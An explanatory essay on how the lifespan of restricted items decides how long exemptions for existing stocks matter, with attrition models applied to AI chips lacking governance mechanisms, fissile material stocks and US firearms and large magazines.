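# How the lifespan of controlled items decides how long exempted stocks matter, from plutonium to AI chips

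## How the lifespan of an item decides how long an exemption matters

When a government restricts a product, it often exempts the ones people already own. A ban on new sales of a rifle may let current owners keep theirs, and an emission standard for new power plants may exempt plants already running. Exempting existing items from a rule that binds new ones is called grandfathering. The legacy stock consists of the exempted items and any others made before the rule could apply to them.

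An exempted stock leaves a gap in the rule for as long as people use it. The gap closes as owners scrap, lose, break or retire what they have, and how quickly this happens depends on the item. A refrigerator runs for a decade or two, while plutonium stays usable for longer than any state has lasted. The question of how long an exemption matters now arises for AI chips. Several proposals would require new chips to carry functions that let outsiders check how their owners use them, but a large and growing number of chips without such functions are already in data centres. One answer is that AI chips lose their value so fast that exempting the existing ones matters little.

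### AI accelerators and the mechanisms they lack

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor designed mainly to multiply very large tables of numbers, the main arithmetic in AI. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, sells the best-known ones, including the A100 and its successor, the H100. Developers wire thousands of them together to train a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses, and cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A government can therefore regulate them with little effect on the chips in phones and cars, and chips, unlike data or algorithms, can't be copied and sent round the world.

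A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the chip) that lets others check or limit where or how someone uses the chip. One kind checks location by timing the chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place, since the delay sets an upper limit on the distance between them. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, favours this method, with physical inspections to follow up leads, though it also finds significant shortcomings. Another kind stops the chip from working unless it holds a current licence. The most ambitious designs count the operations a chip performs, so that a developer could prove to an outsider that a training run stayed below an agreed size.

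Chips already sold lack most of this because nobody required it, and because designers built their existing security features to protect the owner against outsiders. A hardware-enabled mechanism has to resist the owner, who has physical access to the chip and unlimited time. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that current AI chips had some of the necessary parts but not all, and that commercial versions do not typically defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The H100, for example, already contains counters that track its operations, but engineers meant them for debugging and anyone can reach them through firmware (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). They therefore offer the weakest basis for metering an owner who wants to cheat. Better counters need new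 circuitry, which nobody can add to a finished chip.

Retrofitting, or adding a required feature to an item already in use, can still bring exempted stock partly into compliance. CNAS thought firmware updates could deliver early versions of an operating licence. An Nvidia tool that verifies the identity and location of chips covers more than 100,000 of them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about as many as one leading developer might use in a single training run.

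A rule can also apply when an item is moved or transferred, whatever its date of manufacture. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a Michigan congressman offered in June, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on any covered AI chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not cover chips inside the United States, and it rules out location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Under such a rule, an old chip would keep its exemption until it crossed a border or changed hands abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, attached its requirement to the same events. It was still a proposal when The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported, around the start of December 2026, that lawmakers hoped to attach it and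 related bills to the annual defence bill.

### Four lives of one washing machine

An item can "last" in at least four senses, and how long it lasts can differ greatly between them. Suppose, for example, that a launderette buys a washing machine.

An item's physical life is how long someone can keep it working. A mechanic can keep a machine going for twenty years, for example, by replacing its belts, seals and bearings.

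The machine's economic life lasts as long as it earns more than it costs to run and more than a replacement would earn in its place. These two tests can give different answers. Customers might put in more coins than the machine uses up in water, power and repairs for fifteen years. But the shop has room for only ten machines, and after eight years a new model washes twice as much in the same spot. From then on, keeping the old machine means giving up the extra income the new one would bring. If the shop had an empty corner, the owner would buy the new machine and keep the old one too. The replacement test matters only where space, power or something else the machines need is scarce.

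Service life is how long owners actually keep an item in use. This owner is short of cash, puts off buying a replacement until year twelve, and then sells the old machine to a landlord, who runs it for another six years. Its service life is eighteen years. Its accounting life is five years, the period over which the launderette spread the cost in its books, so from the sixth year the machine has no book value even though it is still in use.

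How long an exemption matters depends on an item's total service life across all its owners. The other three measures are evidence of service life, and some are poor evidence. A short accounting life reflects a convention that the company chose, within limits. A falling resale price can mislead, because a machine that has lost 90% of its price is still in use and is now within reach of buyers who could not afford a new one. If a rule aims to keep a capability from certain people, cheap old items may matter most.

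### A model of the legacy stock

The simplest way to turn lifespans into a forecast is to assume a constant attrition rate, the share of a stock that people scrap, destroy, lose or retire each year. Call it d, and call the legacy stock on the day the rule takes effect L0. If the stock shrinks at every moment in proportion to what remains, then after t years the number left is

L(t) = L0 × e^(−dt)

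where e is about 2.718. Setting the result to half of L0 and solving for t gives the stock half-life, the time until half of the legacy stock has left use: 0.693/d. The average item lasts longer than that, 1/d years, because a few survivors go on for a very long time. At 10% attrition the half-life is 6.9 years and the mean life ten. This half-life has nothing to do with radioactive decay, although the mathematics is the same.

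The legacy share is the legacy stock as a fraction of everything of its kind in use. Suppose that on the first day every item in use is exempt, and that the total then grows at a net rate g, after subtracting retirements. Dividing the shrinking legacy stock by the growing total gives

legacy share = e^(−(d+g)t)

If old and new items retire at the same rate, d + g is the rate at which new items enter the stock, some to replace retired items and the rest to increase the total.

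The table shows 100 exempt items under 10% attrition in two cases, one where the total stays at 100 and one where it doubles every year (g = 0.693).

| Years since the rule | Exempt items left | Share if the total is constant | Share if the total doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90 | 90% | 45% |
| 3 | 74 | 74% | 9% |
| 5 | 61 | 61% | 2% |
| 10 | 37 | 37% | 0.04% |

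After five years, about 61 exempt items remain in both worlds, but they are most of what exists in one and are among 3,200 items in the other.

Real equipment rarely retires at a constant rate. Few machines retire in their first years, and many retire around a typical age. Out of 100 new machines with an average life of ten years, constant attrition leaves 61 after five years, 37 after ten and 22 after fifteen. If their lives instead cluster around ten years, with a standard deviation of two, about 99 are still running after five years, 50 after ten and fewer than one after fifteen. Assuming a constant rate therefore understates how much of an exempted stock is still in use in the early years and overstates how long it lasts.

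A legacy stock also takes longer to wear out if purchases grew rapidly before the rule, because more of the items are nearly new when the rule takes effect. Suppose every machine lasts exactly ten years. If owners had bought the same number each year, half of the legacy stock would be gone five years after the rule. If their purchases had doubled every year, 97 out of 100 machines would still be running.

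The size of the legacy stock also depends on when the rule begins. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequately hardened mechanisms, and Ansari reports an estimate of a further four years before enough chips in use would have them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the pool of chips without mechanisms grows throughout any such delay. If the stock doubles yearly, the legacy stock will be 2.8 times its current size after 18 months and 16 times after four years. The share formula doesn't show this growth because it starts at 100% whenever the rule begins.

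### When the share matters and when the number does

Whether 61 items out of 3,200 is a small problem depends on what people can do with 61 items. Some harms scale with the share, so a few old cars in a mostly clean fleet add little to its total pollution unless each one is far dirtier than the rest. Other harms need a fixed quantity. A bomb takes a certain mass of plutonium, and that mass remains just as dangerous even after the world has produced much more under safeguards.

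An exemption for existing AI chips could matter briefly or for a long time, depending on whether the concern is who is ahead or what the chips can train. Ansari notes that the computing power behind leading training runs has doubled about every six months, a 64-fold rise in three years. A cluster that could train a leading model at the start of that period could supply about a sixty-fourth of the computing power for a leading run at the end, so it would matter little to who is ahead. But it can still train the model it could train before, and it can train a better one with more efficient algorithms, which Ansari lists among the main threats to control through computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The old chips' ability to reach a fixed threshold like that does not shrink when other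 people buy more chips.

### The claim about AI chips

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, sets out the optimistic case. He accepts that chips without governance functions will run for years and that a significant fraction of the world's computing power will stay outside any such regime in the meantime. He calls this a genuine limitation but not a fatal one, and points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, and to the end of leaded petrol, both of which put stricter standards on new production and tolerated a transition of several years. If all new accelerators can prove their status to an outsider, the ungoverned fraction falls as they spread. He attaches no rates to any of this, and his argument does not need old chips to go out of use quickly. The stronger claim, that rapid depreciation makes the exemption cheap, adds that step. Spelled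 out, it has four premises:

1. AI accelerators leave use quickly.
2. The total stock of accelerators grows fast.
3. What matters is the legacy share and not the absolute number of exempt chips.
4. The exemption does not itself lengthen the life of the chips it covers.

Some of the premises matter much more than others. If the total doubles every year, the legacy share after five years is 3% if no exempt item leaves use, 2% at 10% attrition and about 1% at 20%. At that growth rate, lifespan hardly affects the share, and someone who cares only about the share could accept that AI chips run for decades. But of every 100 exempt items, the number left is 100, 61 and 37 in the same three cases, and growth does not reduce it. So the speed at which chips leave use, which gives the claim its name, matters mainly to people who reject the idea that only the share counts.

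Growth also reduces the ungoverned share only if the new items comply. If one new chip in ten escapes the rule, through smuggling or because the rule does not bind its maker, the ungoverned share in the doubling scenario is about 12% after five years instead of 2%, and it never falls below 10%.

The premise about the exemption's own effect is the easiest to overlook, because the formula treats d as a property of the item, while much of attrition depends on owners' decisions. If a required mechanism makes new chips more expensive, slower or less private, exempt chips become more attractive, and their owners have a reason to repair them, keep them, or sell them to someone who wants to avoid the rule. Owners of old cars and coal plants have faced the same choice. If these incentives cut annual attrition from 10% to 5%, 78 of the 100 items would remain after five years.

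## Plutonium, enriched uranium and tritium

Rust and wear push owners to scrap their cars, but nothing comparable pushes the owners of bomb material to get rid of it. Plutonium-239, the form weapon designers prefer, has a radioactive half-life of about 24,000 years. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, has a half-life of about 700 million years. In the attrition formula, d is therefore about 0.003% a year for plutonium-239 and a ten-millionth of a percent for uranium-235. Worldwide, decay removes about four kilograms a year from the plutonium now available for weapons and about one gram a year from the whole stock of highly enriched uranium. A rule that exempts the existing stock therefore exempts it permanently, unless someone removes the material.

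### What exists, and when states made it

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium above 20% counts as highly enriched, though weapons usually contain uranium enriched to over 90%. Plutonium forms when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and a chemical plant must separate it from the spent fuel before it can be used in a bomb. Plutonium from ordinary power stations is only 50–60% plutonium-239, but it also works in a bomb.

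The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts, publishes the standard estimates. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the amount at which they can't rule out a bomb. At 90% enrichment, 1,100 tonnes of uranium contains roughly 40,000 times that amount.

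The years when states stopped production allow a good guess at the material's age, which the estimates don't give. IPFM researchers list these years in an appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). Russia, the United States, Britain and China hold about 96% of the highly enriched uranium. The United States stopped making it in 1992, and the other three stopped making it for weapons by 1988. (Russia still makes some for reactors, but the estimate assumes the reactors use it up.) Nearly all of this uranium therefore dates from the Cold War, although the estimate for Russia alone could be off by 120 tonnes either way.

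The same four states and France hold about 98% of the plutonium available for weapons, and all five had stopped adding to it by 1995. Russia ran its last production reactor until 2010, but a 1997 agreement with the United States bars it from using the later output in weapons. Military programmes up to 1995 made about 210 of the 570 tonnes, including material that the United States and Russia have since declared surplus. Most of the rest is civilian plutonium from power-station fuel, some of which also dates from the Cold War.

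### What ages inside a weapon

The core of a nuclear weapon, which American engineers call a pit, changes with time. About 0.5% of the metal is plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.4 years. Americium fissions less readily, so the core slowly becomes a slightly poorer explosive. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) reviewed the evidence in *Pit Lifetime* for JASON, a panel of independent scientists that advises the American government. They concluded that if radioactive decay changed only the core's composition, cores would last from several hundred to over a thousand years.

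Decay also damages the metal. A plutonium-239 atom emits a helium nucleus and recoils as a uranium-235 atom, which knocks thousands of its neighbours out of position. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012), the average atom is displaced once every ten years, and about 90% of displaced atoms return within a fraction of a second. The helium gathers in tiny bubbles. Researchers worried that these bubbles, and the gaps left by atoms that did not return, would eventually make the metal swell suddenly, as some metals do inside reactors, and ruin the shape of the core.

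JASON defines the lifetime of a core by how confident engineers can be in it. The first stage of the weapon must release enough energy to ignite the second. Engineers estimate the margin M by which it exceeds that minimum, and the uncertainty U in their estimate. The lifetime ends when M has shrunk to U. If ageing takes a fixed amount s off the margin each year and the uncertainty stays the same, the lifetime is

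T = (M0 − U0) / s

where M0 and U0 are the values for a new core. With a margin of 3, an uncertainty of 1 and a yearly loss of 0.01, the core lasts 200 years. If better experiments halve the uncertainty, the same core lasts 250 years, although nothing about the metal has changed.

In 2006 Livermore and Los Alamos, the two American laboratories that design pits, estimated that pits last at least 85 years, which was 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates. They had tested metal from pits 15 to 44 years old, along with samples artificially aged to 65 years. JASON reviewed the laboratories' estimates for individual weapons and found credible minimum lifetimes above 100 years for most types and a clear remedy for each of the rest. Livermore kept ageing its samples, which had 7.5% plutonium-238 added, a short-lived isotope that makes damage build up 16 times faster. By 2012 the oldest had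 reached the equivalent of 150 years without any sudden swelling. Livermore projected that a pit would expand only 0.25% in a century.

Later reviews have been more cautious. In a short 2019 letter, JASON reported no impending problem, but warned that the computer models might not be valid for old cores and urged the government to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible". The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons complex, sent the letter to Congress the next year (NNSA 2020). JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports that some ageing effects began to appear after 2010, but judges that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not call present performance into question. Updated estimates for each weapon are due by the 2030 fiscal year.

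NNSA told Physics Today that JASON's earlier lifetime estimates covered most weapon types but not all (*Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*). The disagreement matters because Congress requires the capacity to make 80 pits a year, and *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) suggests that the new findings may complicate the case for that capacity.

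How long a plutonium core meets the standard for an American warhead hardly matters for a rule that exempts existing plutonium. A core that no longer meets the standard still contains bomb material, and a plant can melt it down, remove the americium and cast the metal again.

### Tritium, which does run out

The same warheads also depend on tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that mostly decays within decades. In a modern weapon, a little gas containing tritium undergoes fusion as the core implodes, releasing neutrons that make the plutonium fission more completely, a process designers call boosting. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stock loses about 5.5% a year and about 57% is left after ten years. Constant attrition describes radioactive decay exactly, because an old atom is no more likely to decay than a new one.

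| Share left after | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tritium | 57% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Plutonium-241 | 62% | 9% | 0.8% |
| Plutonium-239 | 99.97% | 99.86% | 99.71% |
| Uranium-235 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If every state stopped making tritium tomorrow and kept what it had, a state with twice as much as its warheads need could maintain its arsenal for 12.3 years, and one with four times as much for about 25. After that, it could move tritium from retired warheads into the remaining ones, but the number of fully boosted warheads would have to halve every 12.3 years. The exempted stock would shrink without anyone having to seize or destroy it. States could still keep simple fission bombs, which need no boosting, but old cores would be harder to keep in service, since JASON's 2019 letter lists changes to the boost gas among the ways to compensate for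 ageing plutonium.

A halt to plutonium production would not force the largest arsenals to shrink. The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988 and still has 38.4 tonnes available for them. Israel may be using a single reactor to make both plutonium and tritium, which decays much faster. IPFM's researchers assume that Israel has used its Dimona reactor partly to make tritium since 1997, and on that basis they estimate its plutonium stock at about 870 kilograms. If the reactor had made only plutonium, the stock could be as high as 1,150 kilograms.

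### The dispute over a cutoff treaty

A ban on new production would therefore leave the present distribution of plutonium and uranium in place. Russia and the United States hold about 90% of the plutonium and 94% of the uranium available for weapons. Diplomats have argued for more than thirty years about whether a treaty should accept this distribution.

In December 1993, the UN General Assembly called by consensus for a treaty banning the production of fissile material, meaning plutonium and highly enriched uranium, for nuclear weapons (Mian and von Hippel, 2015). It gave the task to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where a single member can block talks. The Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon then consulted the members on a negotiating mandate. He reported in *The Shannon Mandate* (1995) that some delegations wanted to discuss only future production, others past production as well,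 and others also the management of existing material. The agreed mandate mentioned only a ban on production, but Shannon added in his report that delegations could still raise the other issues. Every member accepted this wording because it left the question open. A diplomat whose country was blocking the talks later told the Arms Control Association that it was "constructive ambiguity", a way of fudging the problem.

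According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt insisted in the negotiations over the mandate that it mention stocks explicitly. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India replied that the 1993 resolution covered only future production. Earlier resolutions that included stocks had passed by overwhelming majorities but never by consensus. The case for leaving stocks out is practical as well as legal, since a treaty on stocks achieves little without the states that own them. *Taking Stock of the Fissile Material Cut off Treaty Process* (2024), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, adds a reason to begin with production, reporting wide agreement that a world free of nuclear weapons would be impossible without an effective ban on making more material for them.

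Pakistan argues that a ban limited to future production would lock in a disadvantage. In IPFM's *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014), Pakistani ambassador Zamir Akram objected that India had a larger total stock and that the main nuclear exporters had lifted their trade sanctions on India but not on Pakistan. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects fissile material ban* (2024) quotes another diplomat, Usman Iqbal Jadoon, calling a treaty limited to future production a "non-starter" that would preserve existing imbalances.

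Whether India has a larger stock of fissile material than Pakistan depends on which material counts. IPFM's researchers estimate that India has about 0.73 tonnes of weapons plutonium and Pakistan 0.62, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Pakistan also has about 5.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons, while India's six tonnes are less enriched and intended for naval reactors. India also holds about 11 tonnes of plutonium from power-station fuel, which it has set aside for a breeder reactor but could in principle use in bombs. If that plutonium counts, India's lead is very large, and a ban on production would make it permanent.

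Many states without nuclear weapons take a position between the two. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty FMCT Fact Sheet* (2023), they want the treaty to stop states from diverting civilian and declared surplus material into weapons. For plutonium, this would cover up to 430 of the 570 tonnes, only 165 of which are now under international safeguards or monitoring. It would not cover the 140 tonnes available for weapons. Such a treaty would also need a way to check that states had declared everything they made.

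Little has followed from the 1995 mandate. The United States withdrew its support, then reversed its position on verification in 2009. The Conference adopted a programme of work that year, but negotiations still did not begin, according to Dawn's *Pakistan unlikely to drop opposition to FMCT talks*. In December 2012 the General Assembly voted to set up a group of experts who could make recommendations but not negotiate. According to a background paper by UNIDIR, 166 states voted in favour and only Pakistan voted against. Production has continued. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, by Friess, Kütt and colleagues, estimates that Pakistan had 0.58 tonnes of weapons plutonium at the start of 2024. The estimated stock was about 40 kilograms larger a year later.

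If fissile material wore out in twenty years, a state in Pakistan's position could accept an exemption for existing stocks and wait for its rivals' advantage to fade. Because the material lasts, the dispute over the exemption has helped prevent a ban on new production.

### Removing the stock on purpose

Diluting highly enriched uranium is a fairly simple way to shrink stocks of it. A plant blends it with uranium that contains little uranium-235 until the mixture is suitable for power stations but not for bombs. Diluting one tonne from 90% to 4.5% uranium-235 would take about 22 tonnes of natural uranium, and anyone who wanted weapons uranium back would have to enrich the mixture again.

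Russia diluted 500 tonnes of its weapons uranium in this way between 1993 and 2013, an average of 25 tonnes a year, and the United States bought the product as reactor fuel. The programme accounts for nearly three-quarters of the roughly 680 tonnes of highly enriched uranium that states had eliminated worldwide by 2021, according to IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* (2022). Russia still has about 680 tonnes, so it must have started with nearly 1,200. Its stock fell by about 2.8% a year on average, which is equivalent to a half-life of 25 years. Tritium decays twice as fast. At 25 tonnes a year, diluting the remaining world stock of highly enriched uranium would take about 50 years.

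The current pace is much slower. The American stock of highly enriched uranium fell from 481 to 476 tonnes during 2024, and naval fuel accounted for part of the drop. The amount waiting for dilution fell by only 2.3 tonnes, to about 16.

Plutonium is harder to remove because most mixtures of its isotopes work in a bomb, so weapons plutonium diluted with power-station plutonium can still be used in one. A state has to use it as reactor fuel or mix it into waste. Between 2009 and the end of 2024, the United States disposed of 0.8 tonnes of its 95.4-tonne stock as waste and lost another 0.2 tonnes to radioactive decay, according to the American entry in IPFM's *Countries*.

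In 2000 Russia and the United States agreed to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. Russia suspended its part in 2016 and formally withdrew in October 2025. The United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. Russia's stock of civilian plutonium rose from 64.9 to 66.1 tonnes during 2024, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

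Only a promise keeps surplus material out of weapons if nobody has destroyed it. France has said it will make any new warheads it needs from the material it freed when it cut its arsenal in the 1990s. Russia pledged never to use 25 tonnes of its surplus plutonium for military purposes, but it may have renounced that pledge in a law enacted in October 2025.

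## Firearms and magazines in civilian hands

Unlike plutonium, guns wear out, but an owner who keeps a rifle dry and oiled can leave it to a grandchild. Bruce Seiler, who runs a charity that destroys unwanted guns, estimates that many of America's guns could stay in circulation for a century or more if gunmakers stopped work tomorrow (The Trace, 2021). Collectors still trade guns from the Civil War. In a 2015 survey, 21% of owners who had acquired their latest gun more than five years earlier had inherited it.

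Federal law forbids a national gun register, so researchers have to infer how long American guns last. Their estimates of the attrition rate range from almost zero to more than 1% a year.

### Two ways to estimate attrition

One method compares the number of guns that entered the market with the number people say they own. Gunmakers report their output to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). Adding imports and subtracting exports gives about 363 million guns supplied to the US market between 1899 and 2013, and roughly 379 million by the end of 2014. In January 2015 the National Firearms Survey questioned 3,949 adults online, including 2,072 gun owners. About 22% of American adults owned a gun, and owners had 4.8 each on average, which implied a stock of 265 million, with a margin of error of 20 million either way. Subtracting that stock from the 379 million supplied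 suggests that about 114 million guns were no longer in civilian hands.

The usual attrition rate of 1% a year comes from Philip Cook, a Duke University professor who tried to count the nation's guns in the early 1990s. He told The Trace (2023) that the true rate was not zero and was unlikely to be as high as 5%, and that he used 1% as "a conservative 'what if' calculation". The result matched his own survey of owners. Applying 1% a year to production figures since 1946 leaves about 285 million guns at the end of 2014, the top of the 2015 survey's range. A stock of 265 million implies a rate of about 1.3%, and the whole range implies 1% to 1.6%.

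These figures depend on owners telling the truth. When researchers checked survey answers against official records, about 10% of gun owners had not reported owning a gun. If the 2015 survey missed a tenth of the stock, the implied rate drops to about 0.9%. Errors in the production figures probably matter less, because although about 30% of active licensed gunmakers failed to file reports between 2016 and 2020, ATF says most of them were small.

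Estimating attrition by comparing two surveys is riskier. Cook's 1994 survey put the stock at 192 million guns, and factories and importers added about 141 million over the next twenty years, so a stock of 265 million in 2015 implies attrition of about 1.5% a year. But a 2004 telephone survey put the stock at 283 million. Since about 95 million guns were added in the following decade, 113 million would have had to disappear by 2015, or about 4% a year. The researchers concluded that the 2004 figure was too high. Few people had answered the telephone survey, and a few owners with very large collections can distort the estimate. In 2015, 8% of owners held 39% of the guns.

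*The Number and Type of Private Firearms in the United States* lists only three national surveys that asked owners how many guns they had, from 1994, 2004 and 2015. By June 2024, lawyers had cited a newer survey, reported in English's *2021 National Firearms Survey* (2024), in about 50 court briefs, generally to argue that assault weapons, large magazines and the use of guns in self-defence are common. Azrael, Blocher and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Critique of Findings on Gun Ownership, Use, and Imagined Use* that the work had not been peer reviewed. Exempt stocks can therefore also matter in court, since the more of an item people keep, the easier it is to argue that it is too common to ban.

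The other method counts the guns that leave use. New York's police told The Trace in 2021 that they destroy about 6,500 guns a year, and the federal government had destroyed more than 90,000 in a decade. Thieves take several hundred thousand guns a year from private owners, but a stolen gun is still in use. Deborah Azrael, who led the 2015 survey, said "they're not being buried". The Trace guessed that fewer than 500,000 guns leave circulation each year, or about 0.13% of the 393 million that the Small Arms Survey, a Swiss research project, estimated in 2018. Weingarten (2015), writing on a gun-rights site, treated an annual loss of 0.51% as an extreme case, ten times his main estimate.

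Counting the guns that leave the stock gives low rates because most departures go unrecorded, as when a revolver rusts in a flooded cellar or a smuggler takes one to Mexico. Comparing production with ownership includes all these unrecorded losses, but it also counts every gun that an owner hides from a survey as lost. The true rate probably lies between the two results and closer to 1%, since the count of departures leaves out breakage altogether.

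| Annual attrition | Stock half-life | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% (The Trace's guess) | about 530 years | 99% |
| 0.5% (Weingarten's extreme case) | 139 years | 95% |
| 1% (Cook's assumption) | 69 years | 90% |
| 2% | 35 years | 82% |
| 5% (Cook's unlikely upper limit) | 14 years | 61% |

The choice of attrition rate changes the present total by more than 100 million guns. The Trace has since updated its count to 512 million guns produced for the American market since 1899, with about 392 million left at the common 1% rate. The gun industry's trade body puts the number in civilian hands at 506 million, according to Shooting News Weekly's *ATF Data Shows The Number of Guns in Americans' Hands Now Tops*, which implies almost no losses. Azrael told The Trace in 2023 that it was an open question whether the rate should be lower for the past decade or so, when surging sales added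 many new guns.

### The ban that ended before its exempt stock did

In September 1994 Congress banned for ten years the manufacture, transfer and possession of certain semi-automatic guns, which it called assault weapons. A semi-automatic gun fires one shot per trigger pull and reloads itself. The law covered 118 models and variations, many of them civilian copies of military rifles. It also banned most magazines, the containers that feed cartridges into a gun, holding more than ten cartridges. Guns and magazines made before 13 September 1994 stayed legal to own and sell.

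*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), an evaluation for the Justice Department's research institute, reported that Americans owned more than 1.5 million assault weapons when the ban took effect and that industry sources counted at least 25 million large magazines. If 1% of each stock were lost each year, about 90% would have remained when the ban expired in September 2004, or 1.36 million guns and 22.6 million magazines. At 2% a year, 82% would have remained. These attrition rates are for guns, and nobody has measured one for magazines, whose springs weaken and whose thin metal lips bend.

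A higher attrition rate might still not have reduced the number of large magazines, because importers could bring in more that were made before the ban. They brought in 4.8 million between 1994 and 2000, including 3.7 million in 1999. At 1% attrition a year, a stock of 25 million would lose about 1.5 million over those six years, so the exempt stock in the United States probably grew under the ban. Attrition would have had to reach about 3% a year to offset the imports. Importers also had approval for another 42 million, although they may have overstated what they had available. They had to certify that each magazine predated the law, but American officials could hardly check when a foreign factory had made it.

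Magazine prices give some idea of how scarce magazines became. Koper's team used 1,277 handgun magazine prices and 674 rifle magazine prices that eleven distributors advertised in *Shotgun News*, a trade publication, from 1992 to 1998. They adjusted the prices for inflation, capacity, make of gun and distributor. Handgun magazine prices rose nearly 50% between 1993 and 1994 and another 56% in 1995, and in 1998 they were still almost 80% higher than in 1993. Rifle magazine prices rose more than 40% in 1994 but had returned to about their pre-ban level by 1998, probably partly because of imports and military surplus.

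The team needed police records that noted magazine capacity to find out whether criminals used fewer large magazines, but most police forces do not keep them. They found four sources, from Baltimore, Milwaukee, Anchorage and Louisville. Gun crime was falling across the country, which could by itself have reduced the number of large magazines recovered, so the team measured the share of recovered guns that had one.

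| Guns examined | Share with large magazines before the ban | Share during the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, all recovered guns | 13.5% (1993) | 10.3% (2002–03) |
| Baltimore, guns from violent crimes | 14.0% (1993) | 13.7% (2002–03) |
| Milwaukee, guns from murder cases | 20.9% (1991–93) | 32.4% (1995–98) |
| Anchorage, handguns tested as evidence | 26.2% (1992–93) | 22.4% (1995–2002) |

Louisville's records began after the ban, so they can't show a change, but the share there, 24%, was similar to that in the other cities. Baltimore's drop was statistically significant for all guns but did not appear among guns used in violent crimes. Anchorage's drop could easily be due to chance, since it is based on 17 handguns with large magazines before the ban and 57 after it. In Milwaukee the share rose by half. Koper and colleagues concluded that nearly a decade after the law took effect, criminals'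 use of large magazines had not clearly fallen below its earlier level.

The team thought the "immense stock of exempted pre-ban magazines" was the likely reason. The evidence is consistent with this but does not isolate the effect of the exemption. The team could not tell whether offenders had acquired their magazines before or after the ban. Large magazines were also becoming more popular before 1994, so the ban may have slowed their rise. Of the handguns that owners acquired in 1993 and 1994, 38% held ten or more rounds, against 14% of those acquired earlier. The team also saw no jump in criminal use after imports surged in 1999, although one would be expected if supply alone determined how many offenders had large magazines. The study covered only a few cities, and they were not chosen at random.

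Criminal use of assault weapons did fall, even though most of the exempt ones must still have existed. Their share of guns in crime dropped by 17% to 72% in the six cities studied. In Boston, it fell from 2.2% to 0.6%. Price probably explains part of the difference between assault weapons and large magazines. A TEC-9, the assault pistol that criminals used most, cost about $260 before the ban, and a large magazine for it cost less than $20. If both prices double, some buyers will give up the pistol, but few who can afford it will give up the magazine. Assault weapons were also far scarcer than large magazines, and gunmakers soon sold legal versions without the banned features.

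Koper's team expected the law to work gradually as the exempt stock ran down, and thought it might take several more years to have its full effect. They estimated that it would reduce gun violence only slightly at best, perhaps too little to measure, because few attacks involve more than ten shots. Congress let the law expire three months after they finished the report. Mass shooters and other criminals then used these guns and magazines more often, which is weak evidence that the law had begun to work.

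### Guns used in crime are younger than the stock

Rules for new guns can affect crime sooner than the gun stock's 69-year half-life suggests, because criminals do not draw guns evenly from the whole stock. A pistol that someone bought last year and resold is more likely to be used in a robbery than a hunting rifle that has spent forty years in a farmhouse cupboard.

When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it by serial number from the manufacturer or importer to the distributor, and then to the shop that first sold it to the public. The time between that first sale and the recovery is called time-to-crime. In New York City the average fell from 12 years in 2019 to nine in 2022, though New York still has the longest average in the continental United States, according to Vital City's *What We Know and Don't Know About Guns*. On Cook's assumption of 1% attrition, the average American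 gun in 2020 was about 25 years old.

This means a rule for new guns could affect the guns used in crime much sooner than it affects the whole stock. If the ages of guns recovered in New York follow the constant-rate pattern, with an average of nine years, about a third of them are more than ten years old. In the whole stock, at 1% attrition, about 60% of guns were that old in 2020. So if every new gun had to carry some safety feature, after ten years the feature could be on about two-thirds of the guns recovered in New York crimes but only about 40% of all guns.

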